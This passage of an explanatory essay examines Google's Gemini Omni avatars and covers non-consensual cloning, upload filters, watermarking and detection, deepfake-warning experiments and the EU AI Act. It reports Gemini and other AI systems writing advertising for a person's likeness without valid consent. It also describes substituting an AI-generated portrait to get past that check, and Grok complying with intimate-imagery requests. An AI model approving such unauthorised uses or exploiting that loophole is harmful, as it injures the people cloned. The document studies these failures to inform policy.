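Notice is the easiest of the three to add, and Vyond and Vidyard already provide it. It would give Leo a chance to stop a second bad clip, though not the first. Google could combine it with a default end date, say after 30 days, that the owner can change. Jane would then have to remember to renew Karl's access rather than to end it.

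## Clones of people who never agreed

The people in the cases above recorded their own avatars or at least knew that avatars existed. Someone whose face a stranger copies from social media has done neither. Google's best defence is that Avatar's design gives the stranger little help.

### The case for Google's design

Google could have let users clone anyone from a few photos and a voicemail. Instead, it ties its easiest route to a convincing talking clone to a recording by the person concerned. The defence has two premises and a conclusion:

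1. Enrolment admits only the account's owner.
2. Google blocks the other ways to make a talking clone in its products, or they give worse results.
3. So Avatar adds little to non-consensual cloning.

The first premise is doubtful, since Google doesn't appear to match the recorded face to the account. But it's enough here that a person generally has to be present to be enrolled. If Sam has only some holiday photos of his former colleague Rosa, he can't enrol her unless he can fool the liveness check.

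The second premise is easier to test, because Google publishes rules on what people can upload.

### What Google accepts as an upload

Users don't need an avatar to put a real person in a video. Google's product page, *Gemini Omni*, calls avatars "completely optional" and says users can keep uploading their own photos. The table combines the app rules in Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* with the developer rules in its *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*.

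| Upload | What Google accepts | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Photos** | Up to five in the app, if the user has the rights to them | For developers, "certain recognizable people" everywhere, and minors in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
| **Videos** | One in the app; for developers, up to three reference clips of three seconds each | Edits to uploaded videos in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and, in the app, some US states |
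| **Voices** | In the app, the user's own voice, through an avatar | For developers, all audio references and voice editing |

For a photo of an ordinary adult, the main safeguard is the rule about rights. Google can close the account of someone who breaks it, but doesn't describe any check that the person in the photo is the user or has agreed. The rule is also easy to misread, because a photographer can own a picture of Rosa without having her permission to turn it into a video of her dancing.

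Google doesn't name the US states where people can't edit uploaded videos, or explain the restriction. Biometric law is one possible reason, because a stranger in an uploaded video can't tap "I agree" the way someone recording an avatar can.

The second premise holds up best for voices. Google doesn't let developers upload audio, and Omni doesn't use the sound in reference videos. Developers also can't add dialogue to an uploaded video where someone is already talking, and Google has withheld speech editing. These limits make it hard to copy Rosa's voice with Omni alone.

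But a clone can talk without the right voice. Omni generates sound with its videos, so Sam could upload a photo of Rosa and ask for a clip of her speaking in an invented voice. Her sister would probably notice, but people who have never heard Rosa speak would have nothing to compare it with. Sam could also copy Rosa's voice with another company's tool and add it to the video, though the lips might not match as well.

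The custom avatar in Google Vids, described earlier, is another exception, because it needs only one uploaded photo, though it speaks in a stock voice. For the personal avatar in Vids, Luk says that users "upload a selfie and a short voice recording", but this wording is probably loose. Google elsewhere tells users to record their face and voice, which fits the enrolment procedure better. If Luk were right, the personal avatar would be a much bigger exception, since Sam might have both a selfie and a voice recording.

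The rules on children are less clear. Workalizer's *Navigating Gemini's Child Safety Policies* reports that Gemini has refused people's photos of their own children with a message that the image "contains a minor". Google's rules for developers mention this restriction only for the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. The app may be stricter than the developer version. However, Workalizer is a software vendor's blog, so it is weak evidence about Google's policy.

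### A convincing clip without an avatar

In May, a reviewer for The Verge got realistic videos of herself from Omni Flash without enrolling. *Google's new anything-to-anything AI model is wild* (Johnson, 2026) describes how she uploaded an ordinary selfie video, with a neutral expression, to Flow and asked for clips of herself eating spaghetti, sitting on a plane, and biting a baguette in front of the Eiffel Tower.

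Johnson found the results "convincing as hell", apart from a few glitches. The fork clinked unnaturally against the bowl, and the same woman appeared twice in the background of the plane. In one of the Paris clips, the fake Johnson turned her head, revealing a ponytail that the real one didn't have.

She showed the spaghetti clip to her husband, who knew she was testing an AI video tool but not which parts of the clip were fake. He believed she had eaten pasta in front of a camera. His only clue was that he didn't recognise the bowl.

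This evidence comes from one viewer and one clip, but the studies of strangers have none like it. Omni also started from real footage of Johnson's face, which may explain why it did so well. Sam could find similar footage of many people on social media.

The clips were also cheap, at roughly 85 cents each. Johnson used 855 of the 1,000 monthly credits in her $20 plan on about 20 clips and some edits.

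Johnson uploaded her own face, so her test doesn't prove that Omni would accept a stranger's. But she doesn't mention having to prove that the face was hers. Her experience is strong evidence against the second premise for faces, but hardly any evidence against it for voices, because she doesn't report testing speech.

### Filters that look for famous people

Google protects celebrities more than it protects Rosa. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's developer forum, Xerost describes building a service that makes videos of a well-known artist. The artist had signed a licence covering AI-generated video, but Omni rejected the reference photo because it contained "certain prominent individuals".

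The filter seems to block people who look famous, whether or not they have given permission. It rejected a celebrity who had agreed, and users of Flow have complained that it also rejects invented characters who resemble someone famous. If so, it would not block a photo of an unknown person who hadn't agreed.

Google may still be right to have it. A fake video of a president can mislead millions of people, and software can recognise a president much more easily than it can find out what Rosa agreed to. But this protects the public from deception more than it enforces consent.

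The filters have also been uneven across Google's products. In September 2025, Digital Camera World found that Gemini refused a written request for a picture of Donald Trump but produced one from his official portrait. That December, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reported that Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, made pictures supporting all 30 false claims tested, some of them about politicians.

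Omni seemed stricter at first. In May 2026, Android Authority reported that an early user couldn't get a video of Will Smith eating spaghetti, apparently because of the model's safeguards. Yet in October, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) included a Gemini picture of Trump on a golf course with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot. Google appears to restrict videos of famous people more tightly than still images of them, though a handful of examples can't establish that.

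### What audits have measured

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often Omni accepts photos of private people without their consent. The Google DeepMind model card mentions "advanced production filters" and specialist teams' attempts to defeat the safeguards, but doesn't give a success rate. Two independent studies cover related questions.

In March 2026, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues) tested 14 image generators, three of them Google's, with 1,809 written prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Some prompts described the subject without naming it.

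Google's Imagen 3 and 4 refused prompts about superheroes more than three times as often as prompts in any other category, including real celebrities. Celebrities may have needed less protection, because across all 14 models they were the subjects least likely to be reproduced recognisably. In a sample of 56 attempts to depict the actor Daniel Craig, the models refused seven and made a recognisable picture in 19.

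Those figures are approximate because the software that judged whether a picture was recognisable was right only about 68% of the time in a separate check. The researchers also didn't upload any photos, which give a model much more to copy than a name does.

Stricter filters are possible. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or character. The Tow Center found a similar spread when it asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed anything, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, and Sora was highly restrictive.

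The second study, *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026), tested whether Gemini and four other AI systems would write advertising material around a person's photo without valid permission. Each request for the brief and caption of a skincare advert came with a photo of Ren and a note describing what Ren had agreed to. In the runs without valid permission, Gemini still wrote the material in two of 15, and the five systems together did so in 12 of 75.

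When Ren added an explicit rule that a real person's likeness needs authorisation, the systems allowed none of 300 unauthorised requests. In a further test, Ren gave them an AI-generated portrait of Ren, no licence, and a record stating that AI had made the picture. Some systems wrongly approved the advert, including Gemini in four of six runs. The stated reason was always that an AI-generated picture didn't show a real person.

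Sam could exploit this mistake by first making an AI portrait of Rosa and using it in place of her photo. Ren's study used one face and ran each test only three times, and the systems it tested produced text, not video. It shows that the mistake happens, but not how often Omni would make it.

### Whether the conclusion survives

The second premise is roughly half right. Google restricts voices and some famous faces, but Sam can apparently still use Omni to make a realistic video of Rosa.

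The conclusion can still be true even though the second premise is partly false. Avatar adds little to non-consensual cloning if people like Sam wouldn't use it, and the easier it is to upload Rosa's photo, the less Sam needs an avatar.

It would be wrong to conclude more broadly from the argument that Google's products do little to help someone clone a person who never agreed. Rosa has no reason to care whether Sam used the menu entry for avatars or the one for photos.

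Avatar could also indirectly improve clones of people who never agreed to be cloned. Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana went viral* notes that Omni is meant to keep the likeness of whoever appears in an uploaded photo or video. Avatars need the same ability. If Google improves it for people who clone themselves, clones made from uploads of other people will probably improve too. But Google would want consistent characters for ordinary filmmaking anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would be due to avatars.

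### Normalisation and substitution

Some critics worry that accepting self-cloning makes all cloning seem normal. People who are used to seeing friends in invented scenes may think less about whether each friend agreed. Politicians have cloned themselves too; the Columbia Journalism Review article is about Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, deepfaking himself.

The argument moves rather quickly from one practice to another. People have posted selfies for years and still object to hidden cameras. Avatars could even strengthen the expectation of consent, since a friend can use a user's face only after the user invites them. If Google presented avatars as the proper way to put someone in a video, users might start to think it rude to upload a friend's photo instead.

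Google mostly presents avatars as a convenience, though. It advertises that there is "no need to upload your image every time", as if a photo and an avatar were two ways of doing the same job. People are unlikely to learn from this that an avatar involves the person's permission, while an uploaded photo might not.

Defenders of avatars can reply that fewer people will turn to abusive tools if they can clone someone with that person's consent. This is plausible for jokes among friends. If Rosa has shared her avatar and her friends want her in a birthday video, they have little reason to upload her photo.

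It is much less plausible for sexual abuse. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines 1,526 conversations in which Grok complied with requests for intimate imagery. Users referred to the person in the picture as someone else in 1,469 of them, and wrote as though the picture showed themselves in the other 57, or about 4%.

A tool for cloning yourself is no use to the other 96%. It wouldn't help most of the 57 either, because Google prohibits sexually explicit content. The wording of a request doesn't prove whether someone consented, and one person classified all the conversations. But the gap is large enough that a moderate number of mistakes wouldn't change the result.

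Neither side has direct evidence about avatars. Researchers could test normalisation by showing avatar videos to some people and ordinary videos to others, then asking both groups whether they would clone a friend without permission. They could test substitution by checking whether people upload fewer photos of a friend after that friend shares an avatar. Google has the data for the second test, but it doesn't appear to have published anything.

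For now, substitution looks real but small and limited to friendly uses, while normalisation is possible but unproven.

### How much abuse there is

The largest recent figures for sexual deepfakes also concern Grok. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites an 11 June report in which Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had failed to get valid consent to use people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. The report repeated news estimates of about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December 2025, and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January.

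The two estimates are roughly consistent, since 6,000 an hour would produce 1.8 million images in 12.5 days. But the commissioner declined to settle on an exact number. The figures also cover one service during an unusually bad period, so scaling them up to a yearly or worldwide total would be a mistake.

Fraud is even harder to count. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024, which is too low because some victims never report their losses. The total also includes scams that used ordinary phone calls and text messages instead of clones, so it far overstates losses to deepfake fraud.

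In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. A Gemini avatar couldn't have taken part in that call, because it can't answer questions. A scammer might still use a 10-second clip in a simpler scheme, such as a message from someone posing as a daughter who has lost her phone and needs money.

No documented case of sexual abuse or fraud appears to involve a Gemini avatar. This is mildly reassuring, but the feature has been widely available for only six months, and reports of scams often don't identify the software. Fraudsters also have good reason to use other tools, because making a Gemini avatar requires the victim to sit in front of a camera.

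### What Rosa can do about it

Suppose Sam uses Gemini to make two clips of Rosa, one in which she advertises diet pills and one in which she insults her boss. Sam also uses another company's tool to make a sexual video of her. Rosa's options are different for each of the three videos.

She can complain to Google about the two Gemini clips. She needs to be at least 18, have a personal account, and live somewhere that offers Google's selfie check. She also has to upload the clip, so she can't complain about one she has only heard about. The form won't go through if Google's software classifies the clip as not made by Google AI.

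A successful complaint can lead Google to restrict or block Sam's account. Removing the clip requires a separate request, and Google won't tell Rosa how the investigation is going. The form is for images and videos made in the Gemini app, so it may not cover clips from Flow, where Johnson made hers. Rosa has to prove that she is the person in the video, but Google describes no step that required Sam to show he had her consent.

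The US TAKE IT DOWN Act helps with the sexual video. In May 2025, it made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover the diet pills or the insults, and it doesn't give Rosa a right to sue Sam.

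State likeness laws are more useful against the advert. California, for example, lets people sue anyone who uses their name, voice or likeness to sell something without permission. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly protects voices and can also apply to companies whose tools mainly exist to make unauthorised copies. Google would have a strong defence, because Gemini has many other uses. New York's new rule on "synthetic performers" in adverts wouldn't help Rosa because, as Ren points out, it applies only to digital people who aren't recognisable as anyone real.

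The insulting clip is the hardest to deal with because Sam isn't selling anything and the clip isn't sexual. If viewers believe it, Rosa might sue for defamation, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive.

The NO FAKES Act, which is still a bill, would fill some of this gap by giving everyone in the US a federal right over digital replicas of their face and voice, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. The 2025 version would also make companies liable for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, which again probably wouldn't include Gemini.

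Denmark's government proposed something similar in 2025. Its bill would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of themselves that others share without their consent, even if the imitation is neither sexual nor commercial. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. The bill would fit the insulting clip better than the US laws do, although its exception for parody and satire could lead to arguments about whether Sam was joking.

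The EU has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into nudes. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. It could stop Sam from finding an app, but it doesn't by itself take down a video he has already posted.

If Sam posts his clips on YouTube, Rosa may be able to find them with YouTube's likeness detection tool, which the company began offering to creators in its Partner Program in October 2025. A creator submits a government ID and a selfie video, and YouTube searches uploads for AI-altered versions of their face. The creator reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them, but YouTube considers whether a clip is parody before it decides.

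This identity check is stricter than the one for making an avatar, and it means giving Google more biometric data to find misuse of a face. At launch the tool looked for faces but not voices. It also can't search private group chats, where Sam might well send the clip of Rosa insulting her boss.

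## What viewers are told, and when an authorised clone deceives

Rosa complains that she never agreed to appear in Sam's clips. But a clip can mislead viewers even when the person in it agreed to everything.

### Authorised clips and authentic clips

A clip is authorised if the person it shows agreed to it, and authentic if the events happened as shown. A secretly filmed video of a friend is authentic but not authorised. Avatar videos are usually the other way round, because the owner agrees to footage of something that never happened.

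To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something you know or think is false. You can do this without lying, for example by saying something true in a fake setting. Causing a false belief by accident misleads people but doesn't deceive them, and a trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive.

In each of the next four cases, a person uses their own avatar, so the clip is authorised. None of the clips is authentic.

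Tess sends her grandmother an avatar video of herself singing "Happy Birthday" with a full orchestra. She expects her grandmother to laugh, not to think she hired an orchestra, so this isn't deception. A plainer clip is harder to judge. Suppose the avatar says a few warm words in a kitchen, and Tess hopes her grandmother will think she recorded them herself. That meets the definition of deception, and the false belief matters a little because effort is part of what makes a greeting welcome. Still, people have long sent cards with verses someone else wrote, and most grandmothers would probably forgive her.

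Umar types an update about his project and has his avatar deliver it to his team, much as Luk suggests. Everything in it is true, and he means it. His colleagues may assume that he spoke to a camera, but he doesn't care whether they do, so he isn't deceiving them. He would be if he were at the beach and asked for an office background to make his manager think he was at work.

Vera publishes a review in which her avatar wears a pair of headphones and calls them comfortable. She has never touched them. She wants viewers to think she has, so this is deception, and it could cost them money. (An honest reviewer can mislead people too, as when Lifehacker's avatar video showed the wrong phone.)

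Suppose Will has to give a sworn statement. He types a truthful account and generates a clip of himself raising his right hand, swearing to tell the truth and reading the account aloud. Although the account is true, Will hasn't sworn to it, because an oath is something a person has to do himself. If he lets the court think he took the oath, he deceives it about the act that gives a sworn statement its weight. Explaining how he made the clip would avoid the deception, but he still wouldn't have sworn to anything. He would do better to sign the text as a declaration under penalty of perjury, which US federal law accepts in place of many sworn statements.

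A label saying that AI generated the video would help some of these viewers much more than others. After reading it, Tess's grandmother would no longer think Tess had recorded the kitchen video, but Vera's viewers could still think Vera had worn the headphones in the review.

### The case for relying on labels

Google's main answer to worries about deception is to mark what its models generate. Its policy also prohibits using Omni for misleading activities, according to the Google DeepMind model card, but a rule for users doesn't tell viewers anything about a particular clip. An argument that marking is enough needs four premises:

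1. Every avatar clip carries a mark showing that AI generated it.
2. The mark survives when people share the clip.
3. Viewers notice the mark.
4. Noticing the mark corrects what they believe.
5. So labelled avatar clips don't deceive anyone.

### How Google marks a clip

Google uses up to three marks on a video:

| Mark | How Google adds it | How people check it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
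| **Visible watermark** | Puts a small logo on the picture | By looking | The user turns it off or someone crops it out |
| **SynthID** | Makes tiny changes to the picture and sound | With a detector | Heavy editing or a very poor copy can make it unreadable |
| **C2PA Content Credentials** | Attaches a signed record to the file | With software that reads the record | Apps and websites often drop it, and a screen recording doesn't copy it |

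The visible watermark became optional in August 2026. Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI-Generated Media* reports that people can turn it off in Gemini's settings for images, songs and Omni videos, except in countries that require it by law. Turning it off does not remove SynthID or the C2PA record.

Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) welcomes the change and argues that the logo did little to stop deception, since anyone could crop it out. That is true of people who set out to mislead, but Umar would never have bothered to crop his update, and his colleagues would have seen from the logo how he made it. Now he might turn the logo off just because it looks untidy.

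The rules may differ between products. In May, YouTube promised visible watermarks on every avatar video that people publish or download from its tools. For Vids, Luk mentions only SynthID.

**SynthID** is harder to lose. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind watermarks pictures. After a generative model makes a picture, a neural network called an encoder alters it slightly, and a second network, the decoder, can later look for those alterations. Since the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any of its models. The alterations can also carry a short hidden message, the payload, which Google can adapt to different models and uses.

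A simplified example shows how software can detect a change that people can't see. Software could secretly choose half the pixels in a million-pixel picture at random, then raise their brightness by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 and lower the rest by 1. The average brightness of the two halves would then differ by about 2. If the brightness of the pixels typically varies by about 50, chance would produce a difference of only about 0.1. Anyone who knows which pixels to compare can therefore find the mark easily, while to everyone else it looks like noise. With only a tenth of the pixels, chance would produce a difference of about 0.3, still far below 2.

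This toy mark would fail if someone resized the picture, because the pixels would no longer line up with the secret list. SynthID has to work even after resizing, so Gowal and colleagues test it against compression, simple geometric changes and image effects.

Like a liveness check, the decoder can make two kinds of mistake, missing a marked picture or flagging an unmarked one. Gowal and colleagues adjusted each system in their comparison to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, then measured how many marked pictures it missed after common alterations. SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, beat the other methods on both robustness and picture quality. These are Google's tests of its own technology, and they cover still images, not avatar videos.

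Less is known about video. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time of the paper, which suggests that it treats a video at least partly as a series of pictures. Compression can remove much of a video's fine detail, but a 10-second clip at 24 frames per second gives the detector 240 frames to search.

When someone uploads a video to the Gemini app, Google checks the audio and visual tracks separately for SynthID and reports which segments contain it. This could be useful if Karl put the voice of Jane's avatar over real footage of her, because the check might flag only the sound. Google doesn't appear to have published a detection rate for the sound or the pictures in Omni's videos.

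**Content Credentials** record how someone made or edited a file. The software that makes the record also calculates a short code from the file's contents, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If someone changes a frame without updating the record, the file no longer matches the hash.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says the system documents the origin and history of both AI and non-AI content, so a camera could use it to certify real footage. Its weakness is that the record is metadata attached to the file rather than part of the picture, and Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often gets stripped by accident.

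The claim that every clip carries a mark is therefore true of SynthID, at least according to Google, but not of the only mark viewers can see themselves.

### After the clip leaves Gemini

Suppose one of Umar's colleagues downloads his update, trims it and posts it on a social network, where a stranger records it from the screen. The stranger's copy has no Content Credentials, and it has the logo only if Umar left it on and nobody cropped it. It probably still has SynthID, which Google designed to survive everyday handling like this. A determined person can sometimes remove or forge a mark, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

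The mark most likely to survive is thus one that the stranger's viewers can't see. It helps them only if somebody checks.

Google has made it easier to check whether content is AI-generated. In 2025, its separate verification service was open only to trusted testers. When it launched Omni, Google pointed people to the Gemini app, Chrome and Search for these checks. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone site that also recognises content from other companies' tools. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google deletes each upload once it returns the result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours.

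The site doesn't allow bulk queries. This inconveniences researchers and newsrooms, but someone with unlimited access could try thousands of altered copies until one passed. Gowal and colleagues list query limits among the ways to protect a watermark.

### What a clean result means

A clip may be synthetic even if a detector finds nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 clips are circulating and 1,000 are synthetic, including 300 from Google. A detector that recognises only Google's watermark finds 95% of Google's clips and never raises a false alarm. It would flag 285 clips, and 715 of the 9,715 it didn't flag would still be synthetic.

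It flags 285 clips. The other 9,715 include 15 Google clips that it missed and 700 synthetic clips from other companies, so 715 of them, or about 7.4%, are synthetic, compared with 10% before the check.

A better detector would barely change this, but one that covered more companies would:

| What the detector can do | Synthetic clips it finds | Unflagged clips that are still synthetic |
|---|---|---|
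| Find 95% of Google's 300 clips | 285 | 715 of 9,715 (7.4%) |
| Find all of Google's 300 clips | 300 | 700 of 9,700 (7.2%) |
| Find 95% of 600 clips from several companies | 570 | 430 of 9,430 (4.6%) |

This is why the October expansion matters more than a small improvement in accuracy would. It still won't cover tools that add no watermark, and people who want to deceive others have a reason to choose those tools.

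False alarms are a smaller problem. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked clips, the rate Gowal and colleagues used in their comparison, it would flag about nine of the 9,000 real clips. Those would make up roughly 3% of all the clips it flagged.

A correct flag can also mislead people who assume it means more than it does. Google's check flags clips edited with its AI as well as clips generated from scratch, so a real speech with a new background could be flagged. The flag also doesn't show whether the person in the clip agreed to it. Jane's video of herself and a clip that Sam makes from Rosa's photo would both be flagged as made with Google AI.

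### Whether viewers see a label

Hardly anyone will run a birthday video through a detector, so viewers depend on the logo or the service where they watch the clip.

YouTube promises to put its AI disclosure on every video made with its avatars. This is easier for YouTube than for other platforms because the same company makes the clip and shows it. Other platforms have to find a mark that another company added, and Briefly's *Google's Gemini app can check videos* points to a general lack of coordinated tagging.

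In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't look. The test used only one video and is more than a year old, so some platforms may have improved since. Nobody appears to have repeated it with Gemini avatars.

Disclosure is probably worse in private messages. Tess's grandmother and Leo's football team would get their clips in a chat, where the logo may be the only label.

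A general warning that deepfakes exist doesn't make up for a missing label. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants correctly picked out the deepfake from a set of five videos.

The premise that viewers notice the mark is therefore the weakest of the four. They may well notice it on avatar videos on YouTube, but there is little reason to think they do elsewhere once the user has turned off the logo.

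### Whether a warning corrects the belief

Some experiments avoid this problem by making sure everyone sees the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three such experiments for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The first two had 175 and 275 American participants, and the third had 223 participants in the UK.

In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by swapping one actor's face for another's. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. An AI tool generated that clip after training on a single three-minute video of the actor telling an unrelated story, which makes it much like a Gemini avatar.

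Some participants saw no warning. Some saw a general one about the existence of deepfakes. Others saw a specific one, stating that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The researchers then asked whether the person was guilty and why. The table gives the share who thought so because of what was in the video:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
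| Official, fake (first experiment) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Official, fake (second experiment) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real (second experiment) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, fake (third experiment) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real (third experiment) | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

Other participants watched a version of the official's video in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession. Of these, 12.0% in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second called him guilty because of the video. A perfect warning would have lowered the figures for the fake videos to about that level. In the second experiment, the specific warning lowered the figure from 86.5% to 47.1%, roughly half of that drop.

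Some people didn't believe the warning. Between 60% and 82% of those who saw the specific warning before a fake agreed that the video was a deepfake. Most of those who agreed cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw, rather than the warning. This is worrying for labels on avatars, because flaws will become rarer as the models improve.

Even among participants who had seen a warning and accepted that the video was fake, 53.8% in the first experiment, 44.7% in the second and 50.0% in the third still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

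These numbers may overstate the problem. Each group that saw a specific warning before a fake had only 34 to 75 people. The official and the influencer were invented, so participants had almost nothing else to go on. They might reasonably have taken the confession as part of the story, as a film viewer accepts that a character committed the murder. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the framing of the task could explain some of the effect.

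Related experiments make it harder to dismiss, though. In research covered by PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe that fake videos of politicians were real, but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week. Maya's clip of Leo sobbing could work the same way. The whole team knows it's fake, but some of them may still think less of him for a few days.

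Giving people further reasons to doubt the speaker doesn't seem to make a deepfake warning more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested this with a fake video of a witness accusing someone else of a crime.

Clark and Lewandowsky assume that people should ignore a video they know to be fake, because it isn't evidence about reality. That is right for a confession faked by a stranger, but it may not hold for an authorised clone. Umar typed his update and stands behind it, so his colleagues should go on believing it after they see a label. If labels taught people to distrust everything an AI-generated figure says, they would make true messages less useful.

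So the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all four premises held. A label can correct a false belief about how someone made a clip, but Vera's viewers also need to know that she hasn't tried the headphones, and they can't learn that from a label or watermark. Umar's team can't learn from the ordinary wording, "AI-generated", whether he approved the message. "Umar wrote this and his avatar is reading it" would be much more useful to them.

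There is good evidence that clear labels reduce deception about whether events in a clip really happened, perhaps by about half in the conditions that Clark and Lewandowsky tested. This is a good reason to keep the visible mark on by default.

### When people dismiss real footage

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real events. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes the "liar's dividend", in which people with an interest in discrediting genuine videos dismiss them as deepfakes. In January 2021, for example, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a video he had posted himself, in which he conceded the election, was a deepfake.

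A false claim that a real video is fake can make viewers discount it, but doesn't always. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this by putting the same false warning on some of the real videos in their experiments. In the second experiment, the share who judged the official guilty because of the real video fell from 89.7% without a warning to 65.8% with the specific warning. In the third, it fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the false warning didn't significantly change how guilty people thought the influencer was or whether they thought the video was fake.

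The general warning made participants less sure that the official was guilty even when his video was real, although it didn't significantly change whether they thought the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings because they may just make people more cynical about video.

In these experiments the warning seemed to come from the platform. A real liar's dividend usually starts with a denial from the person who has been caught, and viewers know this person has a motive to lie. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but the tactic was largely ineffective when there was a video.

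This finding is reassuring, but it may not hold. People trusted video partly because fakes were rare and usually bad, and these experiments were run before tools let any subscriber make a good fake in minutes.

Avatars could make it more believable when someone denies that a real video is real. If Leo appears in a real video insulting his coach, he can say that someone made it with his avatar. If he has shared the avatar with Maya, he can name her as a suspect. A SynthID check would help, because a clip from Gemini should carry the watermark and real footage shouldn't. If the check found no watermark, Leo could still blame a different company's tool, and the check wouldn't rule that out. Content Credentials from the camera that filmed him would be better evidence, if the camera had added them and they were still attached.

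### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers, who offer an AI system, must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use an AI system, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

The dates changed shortly before the rules began to apply. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that it left the substance of the transparency duties alone. The title goes slightly too far, because, as Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains, companies with generative systems already on the market got extra time to mark their output. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives these dates:

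- **2 August 2026:** Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and providers of new generative systems must mark what they produce.
- **2 December 2026:** Providers must also mark the output of systems that were on the market before August.
- **2 February 2027:** Providers must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn.

Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Under the code, providers should use at least two machine-readable techniques, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Google already attaches SynthID and Content Credentials to Gemini's videos. Omni was on the market in May, so the December deadline probably applied to it.

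The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than this account does. Its definition covers objects, places and events as well as people, if the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. It doesn't require an intent to deceive, so Umar's honest update probably counts. A clip of someone facing a dragon probably doesn't, because the definition excludes wholly fantastical content.

Google doesn't offer avatars in the EU, but the Act can still apply to people elsewhere. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend the duty to disclose to deployers outside the EU who foresee that people inside it will see the result, including those who post deepfakes on the open internet. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

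Private use is exempt from labelling, so Tess doesn't have to label her greeting. The guidelines apply the same exemption to people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. The provider must still add its machine-readable mark, as in the Commission's example of a deepfake on a family Christmas card. Platforms that only pass on other people's clips aren't deployers either. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. Many viewers will therefore see unlabelled avatar clips even though no one has broken the Act.

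If Umar's company sends his update to its office in Berlin, the duty falls on the company, because the guidelines don't treat employees who follow instructions as separate deployers.

If Vera regularly earns something from her reviews, she counts as a professional under the guidelines, and posting on the open internet brings her within the Act even if she lives in Chicago. She then has to add a label that viewers can see from the start, because Google's invisible mark doesn't satisfy her duty. She can use the EU icons provided in the code. She could comply fully with Article 50 and still deceive people about the headphones, which is a matter for consumer law.
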